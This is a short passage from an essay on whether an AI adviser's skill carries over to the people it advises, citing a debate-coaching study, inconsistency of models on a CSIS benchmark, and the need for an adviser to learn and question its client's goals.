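Even an AI with superhuman skill may not make the person it advises superhuman. In chess, a person can copy an engine's moves without understanding them, but a leader has to decide whether to trust the advice and then carry it out through other people. Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence on how well an AI's skill transfers to people. They gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Live advice during the conversations might have helped more than this coaching beforehand. An adviser must also be consistent, which the models in the CSIS benchmark often weren't. Finally, an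 adviser has to find out what its client wants and say so when that goal is a mistake. Chess ratings and shares of surplus measure neither ability, because a player receives its goal from the rules.
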